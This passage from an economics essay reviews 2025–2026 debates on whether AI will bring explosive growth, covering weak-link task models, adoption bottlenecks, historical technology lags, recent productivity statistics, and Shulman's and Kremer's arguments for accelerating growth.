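In a simple example, 100 workers are spread evenly over 100 tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and output is 1. AI then does 50 of the tasks for free and in unlimited quantity. If the 50 displaced workers do nothing, output doubles. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those has two workers, and output doubles again. Spread over 30 years, this quadrupling comes to about 4.7 percent growth a year.

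| Tasks automated | Output if workers stay put | Output if freed workers move | Yearly growth over 30 years if they move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 4 times | 4.7 percent |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 100 times | 16.6 percent |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 10,000 times | 35.9 percent |

Output quadruples whenever the number of human tasks halves and the workers move to the remaining ones. Going from 98 automated tasks to 99 therefore multiplies output by as much as automating the first 50 did. With 90 tasks automated, output is still only a hundredth of what it would be at 99, though someone who had watched AI take over those 90 might reasonably think that most of the gains had arrived.

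The example assumes that machines are free and that workers can change occupations instantly, and it leaves out land and energy, so the bottom row is not a forecast. But it does show that "people will always be needed for something" is a weak argument for slow growth. In the example, if people are needed for only one task in a hundred, that task still limits output, but to 10,000 times the original level.

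### Past automation and future growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to fit a richer version of the model to the American economy. No official statistic records how many tasks machines already do, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated them in each decade. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, and firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

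They combine these estimates with productivity data and an elasticity of 0.3, and conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Most growth came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

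They call their use of ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation "heroic". If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's figure, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an equation in which some output funds research, which produces ideas that improve the machines. In a scenario where AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, income per person is only about 3 percent higher in 2040 than if growth had stayed constant, and 13 percent higher in 2060. Growth reaches just 2.5 percent by 2075. The results for the next 75 years look almost the same whether machines can eventually do every task or 3 percent of tasks always require humans.

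In the other scenario, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the equations must leave out physical limits. The simulation starts around 2020, but the real economy didn't switch to 4.2 percent growth then. Its dates are better read as years after a switch that hasn't happened yet.

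The conditions for explosive growth depend on what becomes of the last human tasks. If machines eventually do all of them, growth explodes. If people keep a fixed share forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. In the case between these, the human share keeps shrinking toward zero but never gets there, and the outcome depends on the strength of the feedback from ideas to output and back to ideas. They call this strength Φ and give an approximation for it:

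Φ ≈ (growth of workers' own productivity + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

Growth explodes when Φ is above one. Φ is approximately (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or nearly 1, for private business and about 2 for the computer industry. The full calculation for private business gives 0.95, so growth would climb very slowly before settling at 19 percent a year.

With a value so close to one, small changes in the assumptions can reverse the long-run forecast. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5, and growth exploded in the same in-between case. But that version's forecast for 2040, the 4 percent gain that Coey discussed, is close to the later 3 percent. If automation continues at its historical pace, the elasticity has very little effect on the forecast for the next fifteen years, though its effect over the next century is enormous.

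AI's total contribution may be larger than that 3 or 4 percent, which is measured against an economy that keeps growing at about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti attribute most past growth to automating new tasks, so AI may be what sustains the 2 percent. In slides for a Stanford reunion in May 2026, Jones called this a pessimistic but possible view.

### Free software and idle accountants

Jones (2026) made the case for a wider audience in *AI and Our Economic Future*, published in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate, but he expects weak links to slow the acceleration. Americans now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but their productivity has not risen in proportion.

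The journal's managing editor summarized the article in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would help but would come nowhere near transforming it. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, GDP rises by only 19 percent even if AI replaces all cognitive labor.

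Jones and Tonetti's paper shows where such a low number comes from. If a group of tasks accounts for a share *s* of GDP and becomes free, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). With cognitive labor at a third of GDP and an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by 19 percent. But the calculation assumes "no other changes", so the displaced workers, who earn half of all wages, contribute nothing afterwards. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48 percent. Over a decade, that would add 4 percentage points to yearly growth instead of less than 2. It would be very strange for an economy to leave half its workforce idle for decades, but plenty of office workers would make poor electricians, so the true gain is probably somewhere between the two figures.

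In the Stanford slides, Jones also says that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have "modest effects". If the links are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.3, output more than doubles when workers stay in their current jobs and rises fifteenfold when they move to the other three links. The effects are modest only if the 17 links accounted for very little spending to begin with, as software does.

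Jones later moved to Anthropic, whose research institute released *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026). The paper uses the same kind of model with an elasticity of 0.5. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. They give no probabilities for either scenario.

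The paper with the 15 percent scenario also includes one that Cowen would find easy to accept, which weakens any suspicion that the 15 percent reflects Jones's new employer. Both scenarios use the same elasticity. They differ mainly in how much work AI takes over by 2030, how widely people use it and how much it improves each task, all of which the researchers choose before they run the model.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

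In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) answer "Probably not", and they have bet money on it. They describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think its capabilities are already exploding. They stress that standard growth theory doesn't rule out double-digit growth, but they find it very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline.

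Predicting growth of 4.7 percent a year is less cautious than it sounds, because an economy growing at that rate doubles in fifteen years and quadruples in thirty. Output also quadrupled in the example above, when AI made half of all tasks free and the workers moved to the other half. At 16.6 percent, the economy would be ten times as large in fifteen years. Moll and Imas suspect that people who casually predict such rates would hesitate if asked how rich they expect to be in 2041.

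In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

1. Firms automate quickly and throughout the economy. In the example, freeing half of all tasks in fifteen years instead of thirty raises growth from 4.7 to 9.7 percent.
2. People keep spending a lot on the things that firms have automated. The cost disease works against this whenever people also want things that need human workers or scarce materials.
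3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest in order to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy a lot of economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

The condition about spending is the hardest to get around with better technology. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas suggested that a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved would stay scarce. For example, parents might not want a robot to teach kindergarten even if it taught superbly. As everything else got cheaper, people would spend a larger share of their money on such work, and its slow improvement would slow growth more.

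Weak demand is a more familiar worry. A post on Imas's newsletter, *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, quotes the writer Martin Ford's argument that the people who depend on wages are also the people who buy what companies make. But most of the wages that workers lose become income for the owners of machines, who can spend it or build more machines. Total demand falls if those owners do neither, and the basic task model assumes that this doesn't happen.

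A few years of very fast growth doesn't seem to require explosive progress in research. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent with very little contribution from faster innovation, because automating existing work is enough. They leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so they probably underestimate innovation's contribution. But growth from automating existing work would slow once that work ran out, so Moll and Imas have a stronger case if they mean lasting growth.

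### Where the elasticity comes from

Jones and Tonetti infer the elasticity between tasks from studies of the elasticity between capital and labor. The average is 0.3 according to one review of many such studies, and newer estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. These figures should be upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because they also include the effect of firms switching a task from workers to machines.

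Their more striking evidence is the share of American business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3 percent, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, businesses should be devoting a growing share of their spending to it. The falling share is another example of the cost disease, and good evidence that computers have so far been poor substitutes for other inputs. It is weaker evidence about AI because, as Shulman argues, computers took over only a few kinds of task.

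The value of 0.5 in the Anthropic paper has less evidence behind it. Korinek and colleagues trace it to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and they acknowledge that other estimates are above one. The argument about weak links holds only if the value is below one. At one or higher, making even a single task infinitely productive would make total output infinite.

The elasticity may not have a single right value. Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, point out that training an AI model for a task is a fixed cost. A company that inspects a million parts a year can spread this cost over far more work than one that inspects a hundred, so AI has a bigger advantage over workers where there is more of the same work to do. Their model, which they apply to computer vision, derives how easily AI can replace workers instead of assuming it. This elasticity between AI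 and workers is different from the one between tasks, but the result is another reason to be careful with averages from the past.

### Whether AI removes the weak links

Coey mostly criticizes what Jones and Tonetti hold fixed. In their model, new ideas come from one general stock that improves machines at every task, and nobody can direct research at the tasks that slow everything else down. But if electricians were the last scarce workers, whoever invented a robot electrician would make a fortune. Coey also doubts that decades of old data can show how AI will change research or give enough weight to the last three to five years. These are good objections, though directing research at a problem doesn't guarantee a solution, as decades of expensive research on Alzheimer's disease have shown.

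He also suggests adding "digital workers" that companies could multiply by investing in them. This would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely in any task they do well enough, and companies can already buy more of them. AI would change the results if it did well at the tasks where earlier machines did badly.

The version of the paper with the computer-industry scenario appeared eighteen days after Coey's post. It allows for much faster progress, but still includes no way for researchers to target the weak links.

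*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which Bayesian Investor wrote after hearing Jones speak, makes a bolder criticism. The post reports that Jones and Tonetti were by then using an elasticity of 0.2, but the blogger argues that this number stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building and looking after a dementia patient through a confused night. The blogger expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any such task that growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario Jones presented.

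Shulman made much the same argument about machines that can do every job, and within the model it is mostly right. But the real economy also needs land, minerals and energy. The Bayesian Investor post accepts that energy could become a weak link, in which case the elasticity would matter for energy as it now does for labor. The post's argument also depends heavily on general-purpose robots arriving around the end of the decade. Its main evidence for that date is AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks, which the blogger expects to carry over to physical ones.

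The idea that growth doesn't require every human task has some merit. The model treats each task as essential forever, but a company that can't automate its reception desk can do without one. Professional sport, another of Jones and Tonetti's examples, could stay entirely human without stopping anyone from building a factory. It could still slow *measured* growth if people spent a growing share of their income on tickets. Factories might then multiply fast enough to satisfy the blogger while the GDP figures looked more like Moll and Imas's.

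Of the four claims about a large increase in cognitive input, the model fits the delay claim best. It does not support the no-gain claim, since freeing any task that people pay for raises output. The small-gain claim matches the first few decades of Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, but growth then keeps rising unless some tasks are never automated. Jones expects the large gains to come late because, as he writes in the working-paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links".

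The model also allows large gains, even with a low elasticity, if automation is fast and reaches physical work. With an elasticity of 0.3, automating half of all human tasks over thirty years gives growth of about 3.4 percent a year, provided the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Automating 90 percent of tasks in fifteen years gives about 25 percent a year.

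## The view that adoption sets the pace

The task model doesn't explain why firms automate tasks at the speed they do. Some writers try to explain it by arguing that the world already has more good ideas than it can use. On their view, growth can therefore rise only as fast as people reorganize their work, companies and laws, however clever AI becomes.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known version of this view is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They argue that a technology passes through several stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can go. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use them, and eventually organizations,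 business models and laws adapt. A model may pass the bar exam years before anyone sells a product that lawyers can rely on. Even then, a law firm that bills by the hour has little reason to work faster until it changes how it charges.

Whether AI is already spreading quickly depends on whether one counts users or hours of use. Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, report that nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using AI tools by late 2024, a faster start than personal computers or the internet had. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, cites a similar figure but adds that AI use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labor productivity, or output per hour worked, at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which would follow if AI makes an hour of work 25 percent more productive. Many people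 can therefore adopt a technology while output hardly changes.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion." Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day. But when OpenAI released GPT-5, it made ChatGPT pick the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's critics, because it shows that some barriers to adoption are just awkward design, which a company can fix quickly.

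Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so they found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them new supporters. Their forecast is therefore a claim about the value of thinking, but it is hard to test, because they say a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't count against it either. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, but even then they doubt that superintelligence would follow, since many of the bottlenecks are outside the AI itself.

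More recently, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still expect human and organizational change to set the pace. Their new point is that people shouldn't just name a bottleneck and stop there. If clinical trials delay new drugs, they want to know how to run trials faster. They have founded a research organization, STABL, to work on such questions. That seems sensible, but it implies that more thinking can loosen the bottlenecks, and AI might do some of that thinking.

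### Plenty of ideas and slow growth

In *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* (2026), published by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, the economists Nathan Goldschlag and Adam Ozimek offer statistical evidence that ideas are not the scarce input to growth. They start by asking why productivity growth was weak between 1980 and 2020 even though the share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled. If the reason is that each researcher now finds less, the economy needs many more researchers, which AI could provide.

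A team led by Teresa Fort, which included Goldschlag, looked for the reason in more than forty years of data on American businesses. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and that an idea still helps a firm grow about as much. But growth has drifted downward across all firms, regardless of their ideas. The study does not identify the cause. Goldschlag and Ozimek suggest that the methods of the best firms now spread more slowly, that slower growth in the labor force has meant fewer startups, and that large companies use political connections to hold off competitors.

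This supports the adoption view less than it first appears to. If an idea helps a firm grow as much as ever, more ideas should still mean more growth, only from a lower starting point. This would not hold if firms grow mainly by taking customers from each other, because their gains would partly cancel out. Patents, one of the study's main sources, are also a rough measure of ideas, since companies can file more of them without thinking of anything better. If a shortage of new workers is partly responsible for slower growth, AI workers might relieve it directly. Goldschlag and Ozimek accept that AI's ideas may raise growth, but argue that ideas alone may not bring a boom.

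### Sectors that need permission

The economist Eli Dourado made a more concrete case in 2023, going through the economy sector by sector. Housing is expensive largely because of land-use rules, which better software doesn't change. New energy projects wait for permits, and American transportation suffers more from regulation than from a lack of technology. In health care, the cost of drug trials has soared for reasons that have little to do with science. Dourado had once expected the internet to break real estate agents' hold on home sales, and it didn't. He expects AI to transform the making of media, but media account for perhaps 2 percent of world output.

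His four sectors make up more than a third of the American economy, according to the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023). That share isn't enough on its own to keep growth near 2 percent. If a third of the economy didn't grow while the rest grew by 10 percent a year, total growth would start at about 6.7 percent, and the cost disease would then lower it. For growth to stay low from the beginning, much of the rest of the economy must also adopt AI slowly.

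Ramani and Wang think slow adoption will hold back much of the progress that more thinking could bring. They point out that trend growth in income per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3 percent a year, despite steam, electricity and computers. They also give good examples of technology that people have but don't use. Drivers on the London Underground earn close to twice the national median, although machines that could wholly or partly replace them have existed for decades. In San Francisco, police officers still direct traffic at rush hour.

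The essay's technical half has held up less well. It quotes a verdict that engineers had "comprehensively failed" to build AI drivers, which Ramani and Wang took as a bearish sign for AI. That failure turned out to be temporary. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were citing self-driving cars as something people resist even though the cars are safer than human drivers. The remaining obstacle in that case was political, though, as the adoption view would predict.

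### Steam, electricity and computers

Much of the adoption view's appeal comes from history. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared computers, which then seemed to be doing little for productivity, with the electric motor. Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Engineers packed the machines close to the shafts, often on several floors. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept everything else, and they gained very little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor, which let them remove the shafts, build light single-story factories and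 arrange the machines in the order of the work. Owners took time to learn this, and those whose old plants still ran had good reason to wait until they wore out.

| Technology | Starting point | When the gains appeared | Lag | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | After 1830 | About 60 years | Smaller than historians once thought |
| Factory electrification | Edison's stations, 1882 | 1920s | About 40 years | Total factor productivity growth in American manufacturing rose from under 1 percent a year to about 5 percent for a decade |
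| Computers | First microprocessor, 1971 | 1995 to about 2004 | About 25 years | American labor productivity growth rose from about 1.5 percent a year to nearly 3 percent for about a decade |

The finding about steam comes from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. The IMF (2025) explains that steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to affect the total much, and that the full benefit also required workers to move into factories. David found that the spread of electric motors could account for about half of the acceleration in the 1920s. A decade of 5 percent growth raises output per unit of input by about 63 percent, so the delayed gain was large.

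Robert Solow, who founded the modern theory of economic growth, wrote in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth sped up eight years later and then slowed again, leaving output per hour roughly 14 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Economists usually attribute much of the gain to computers, though trade with China was also opening up in those years.

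The lags seem to be getting shorter, but that depends on the starting dates. The lag for computers is 44 years, longer than for electricity, if one counts from the first commercial computers in 1951 instead of from the microprocessor. The lags also include years when the technology was poor or expensive. Electric power became much cheaper between 1882 and 1920, and a computer from 1971 could do very little. Some of the delay that people blame on slow institutions occurred because the technology was not yet worth adopting. If AI improves faster than motors did, that part of the delay should shrink.

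The history best supports the claim that a new technology requires much expensive reorganization before it brings economic gains. It is weaker evidence about how high growth can go. Electricity and computers each brought a burst of faster growth that faded. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, describe the same pattern for inventions such as the light bulb. They treat AI's effect on innovation itself as the crucial open question, which the history of adoption can't settle.

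### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) showed how this rearranging can distort the statistics. Imagine a company whose 100 workers make 100 units a year. It buys an AI system and assigns ten workers to redesigning its procedures, so output falls to 90 units and measured productivity drops by 10 percent. But the ten workers are producing a better way of running the company, which statisticians mostly don't count. The next year all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity jumps by 28 percent, because output has risen from 90 to 115, but the real improvement is 15 percent. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J.

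They applied the idea to computer hardware and software and estimated that, by the end of 2017, total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher than official figures showed. Their explanation is plausible for AI too, since companies are spending heavily on training and new procedures. But it can also be used to excuse wasted spending. A company that redesigns its work badly has the same dip in the first year, and only later years show whether the spending created anything. Weak productivity during an investment boom may therefore come before a large gain, but it isn't evidence that one is coming.

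### China's backlog of known technology

If ideas are plentiful and adoption is slow, a country with a very large stock of unused ideas should show how fast adoption can be. China was such a country in 1978, when its government began to reform the economy. Rich countries already had factories, fertilizers, container ports and telephones that China mostly lacked. China's output then grew by nearly 10 percent a year for three decades, according to official figures that some economists think are too high. Growth of exactly 10 percent a year would multiply output about seventeen times in thirty years.

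Some of the institutional change was very fast. Between 1979 and 1984, nearly all of China's collective farms handed plots to individual households, who could keep or sell what they grew beyond a quota. The grain harvest rose by about a third between 1978 and 1984. Farmers also used more fertilizer, but much of the improvement came from the new rules. This supports the claim that institutions can hold back output that people already know how to produce, but it counts against the further claim that institutions can only change over generations.

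As Cowen told Patel, catching up is easier than leading. A Chinese manager could visit a working factory, hire its engineers or invite its owner to build another one in Shenzhen, but nobody can visit a hospital that has reorganized around an AI much better than today's. China also invested an unusually large share of its income, and its government could overrule opponents in ways that a California mayor can't. Many other poor countries had access to the same technologies but grew slowly. Economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, whom The Gradient cites, found that how intensively countries used new technologies explains a large part of the differences in their incomes during the twentieth century.

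China is therefore closer to a best case than a typical one, yet after more than four decades its income per person is still only about a third of the American level, adjusted for prices. But the example weakens the idea that institutions limit growth to 2 or 3 percent a year. If AI gave rich countries a large backlog of proven, unused methods, they would be in something like China's position in 1978. Growth well above 3 percent would be possible while they worked through the backlog, though how much of it they were willing to use would depend on politics.

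### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

The latest official productivity figures are good but not extraordinary. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.2 percent over the quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on December 8. That was the fastest rise since 2020, but the bureau's first estimate was an annual rate of 3.6 percent, so a single quarter doesn't deserve much weight. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, productivity rose by 2.4 percent and output by 2.6 percent.

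Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. The increase of 0.8 percentage points is more than Cowen expects from AI. But nearly three years of the faster growth came before the release of ChatGPT, and 2.3 percent is almost exactly the average since 1947. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the pickup is mostly due to causes that predate generative AI. They think large and lasting effects are likely later, but find that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

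AI can also raise growth simply because companies spend money on it. A new data center adds to GDP as its owner builds it, even if nobody finds a good use for it. Spending on imports, however, doesn't add to GDP. If a company spends $100 million on a data center and $70 million of that goes to imported chips, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $30 million, because the chips are part of another country's output.

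This helps explain why estimates of the effect of AI investment differ so much. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, credits it with about 1.3 percentage points of recent American growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs puts its contribution in 2025 at essentially nothing, because most of a data center's cost goes on imported hardware. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that AI-related spending made up 39 percent of growth in the third quarter of 2025. A Taiwanese commentary compares these last two estimates (張, *巨額投資撐增長 生產力紅利滯後 AI經濟貢獻的兌現悖論*, 2026). *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another Federal Reserve analysis, adjusts for imports and still finds a meaningful contribution from 2025 through early 2026, though it varies a lot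 from quarter to quarter.

The effect of *using* AI is much harder to find. Soto and colleagues compare industries whose work AI can do, such as finance and information, with others such as construction and hospitality. Productivity has grown faster in the first group, but it was already doing so before generative AI. A widening gap would be an early sign that AI was raising productivity, and the gap hasn't clearly widened. In March, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reported that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between the two across the whole economy but gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, do find that AI raises productivity in their main model, but the result is less robust in an alternative one.

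If adoption sets the pace, we should expect large gains on particular tasks and almost none in total productivity at this stage. We should expect the same if AI's gains will always be confined to a few tasks. Suppose programmers write code 30 percent faster but the code then waits two weeks for review. The company might speed up its reviews next year, or never. Today's productivity figures would be the same in both cases, so they can't be used to decide between the two views.

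### When AI does the adopting

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, stresses how different AI may be from earlier technologies. For the speed of adoption, the most important difference is probably that AI can help with its own adoption. An AI agent can read a company's procedures, write the software that connects it to an old database, draft new procedures and answer the staff's questions about them at any hour, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself. Much of the work that took decades with motors and computers was thinking, which AI can do for less money.

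AI may also help good methods spread. A reader of EIG's post pointed out that AI systems can pass on a whole body of knowledge in seconds by sharing their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. A backward firm could then rent the same expertise as the leader in its industry. Its managers would still have to act on the advice, but in an open market they can't refuse forever, because a new company that uses AI from the start can undercut them.

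This reply is strong for software, accounting, marketing and much other office work, where adoption mainly requires learning and redesign. It is weaker where adoption means replacing buildings and equipment. AI might draw up the plans for a new factory in an afternoon, but somebody has to pay for the factory and build it, and the owner of a working plant still has a reason to wait.

More intelligence helps least with legal and political barriers. The London Underground already has access to the technology it needs to run more trains without drivers, and a cleverer plan for installing it wouldn't make the drivers agree. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of American air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century although everybody can see the harm the delay does. In such cases AI can help work out a compromise, for example by calculating how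 much compensation the drivers would accept. It can also help people who want to block a change. Ramani and Wang quote the journalist Callum Williams, who observed that a homeowner fighting a new building can now produce a well-written objection of 1,000 pages in five minutes, and someone has to respond to it. The planning office can use AI to read the objection, but if the homeowner wants delay and the law guarantees a hearing, faster reading won't help much.

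Political barriers can be removed, as China's farmers found. When a ban does more harm, more people have a reason to fight it, and a company barred from one state may be able to show in another that its product works. Better AI should therefore weaken some of these barriers, because keeping them would mean giving up more. But that pressure works through elections, court cases and negotiations, which take years. AI would also need permission for the parts of adoption it could carry out itself. Before an AI can reorganize a hospital, the hospital has to give it access to the records and the authority to change how people work, and the board can delay that decision indefinitely.

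## The case that more thinking would change a great deal

Shulman asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all of its work, including management, whereas the skeptics mostly picture AI joining an economy that people still run. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he and Wiblin discuss output doubling in well under a year, compared with about fifteen years for the world economy today. Machines that merely matched skilled people would be enough, provided they could build more machines like themselves.

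### Copying the whole economy

Suppose a country has 1,000 workers and 1,000 machines. Doubling only one of them would add little output, because production needs both. If the country doubles both, it has a second copy of everything, so its output should roughly double. Today it can double its machines in a few years if it saves enough, but workers take about twenty years to grow up. Shulman estimates that a human population can grow by at most around 4 percent a year.

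If AI and robots could do every job, companies could build workers the way they now build machines. Ignoring wear and tear, the economy's growth rate would be the share of output reinvested, multiplied by what each dollar's worth of workers and equipment produces in a year. If a robot and its equipment cost $100,000 and produce $100,000 worth of goods a year, an economy that reinvests a fifth of its output would grow by 20 percent a year. If they cost $50,000 and produced the same amount, it would grow by 40 percent.

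Shulman thinks the costs could be very low. When he spoke in 2024, a chip with roughly the computing power of a human brain sold for about $30,000, which a professional on $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. Chips would cost more if their makers were expanding at top speed and had to recoup the cost of each new factory within a year or two, but he thinks the gap between the chip's price and a professional's pay is wide enough to absorb the increase. An industrial robot costs $50,000 to $100,000 and could replace several workers if it had good enough software. The best solar panels already take less than a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them.

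He also points out that fruit flies, which have brains and moving parts, can multiply a hundredfold in a matter of weeks. The comparison is generous to robot factories, because flies eat food that other organisms have already made, while a factory also needs mines, refineries and roads, and the whole system can grow only as fast as its slowest necessary part. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a more cautious example, in which automated factories take two years to build copies of themselves and devote three-quarters of their capacity to doing so. Even then, the number of factories would grow by about 32 percent a year.

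Shulman expects waste heat to be the hardest limit to get around on Earth. If energy use rose in step with output, capturing 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the planet would allow about ten doublings of output.

Economists often tell him that somebody would still have to do the marketing or manage the company. He replies that those are jobs too, so a machine that can do every job can do them. That is right, but the argument depends on machines being able to do every job. If they can do only nine-tenths of the tasks, the remaining tenth limits the copied economy, and the weak-link model applies again.

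Another worry is that the same number of people would have to find uses for everything the machines made. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) answer in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that rich people already consume many times more than the average person, so raising everyone to that standard would increase output enormously and, given enough resources, require no new inventions.

### Why computers haven't done this already

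Companies have been copying computers for decades without any such boom. One reason is that computers could do only a narrow range of tasks. Another, Shulman points out, is that the world has never had much computing power compared with its brains. If one of those $30,000 chips matches a brain, making ten million of them in a year adds ten million brains to the world's eight billion, an increase of about an eighth of 1 percent. Earlier computers were closer to an ant's brain, so nobody would expect doubling their number to double the economy.

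The comparison with brains is loose, because computing power alone is a poor guide to what a machine can do. Still, Shulman gives a good reason not to treat the computer's modest record as a forecast for AI. He also makes a testable prediction that extra computing power will bring in more revenue as AI learns more kinds of work. If that revenue grows faster than the rest of the economy, computers' share of business income should rise, but Jones and Tonetti found that it has fallen so far.

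### More people, more ideas

Duplication alone makes an economy bigger but not more advanced. The optimists add that a bigger economy has more minds looking for new ideas. Any number of people can use the same idea, so inventing the plow takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers will use it or a million. The economist Michael Kremer argued in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) that this process could explain a million years of human history.

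His simplest model rests on two assumptions. Each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. And for most of history, as Thomas Malthus believed, better technology led to more people instead of higher incomes, so population grew only as fast as technology allowed. Together they give

growth rate of population = constant × size of population

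This is much faster than ordinary compound growth. If a population of 100 million takes 1,000 years to double, the next doubling takes 500 years and the one after that takes 250. Continued indefinitely, these doubling times add up to 2,000 years. The model therefore predicts an infinite population by then, so the pattern must end sooner.

Kremer's data fit the model well until recently. By his estimates, the world's population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from the year 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it grew by about 2 percent a year. Over the whole series, growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. Growth slowed after the 1960s, which Kremer attributes to people having fewer children as they became richer.

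Optimists find this history interesting because, although extra output no longer produces extra people, it could produce extra AI workers, whose ideas would raise output further. If Kremer is right about the past, AI would restart a feedback loop that drove growth for most of human history.

World totals can't separate the effect of population from that of anything else that rose over time. Comparing modern countries doesn't help much either. Kremer notes that Belgium is rich because it can use technology invented elsewhere. He therefore looked for places that couldn't exchange ideas. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Larger regions would have begun with more people and should have advanced faster.

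| Region | Land area (million square km) | People around 1500 | People per square km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
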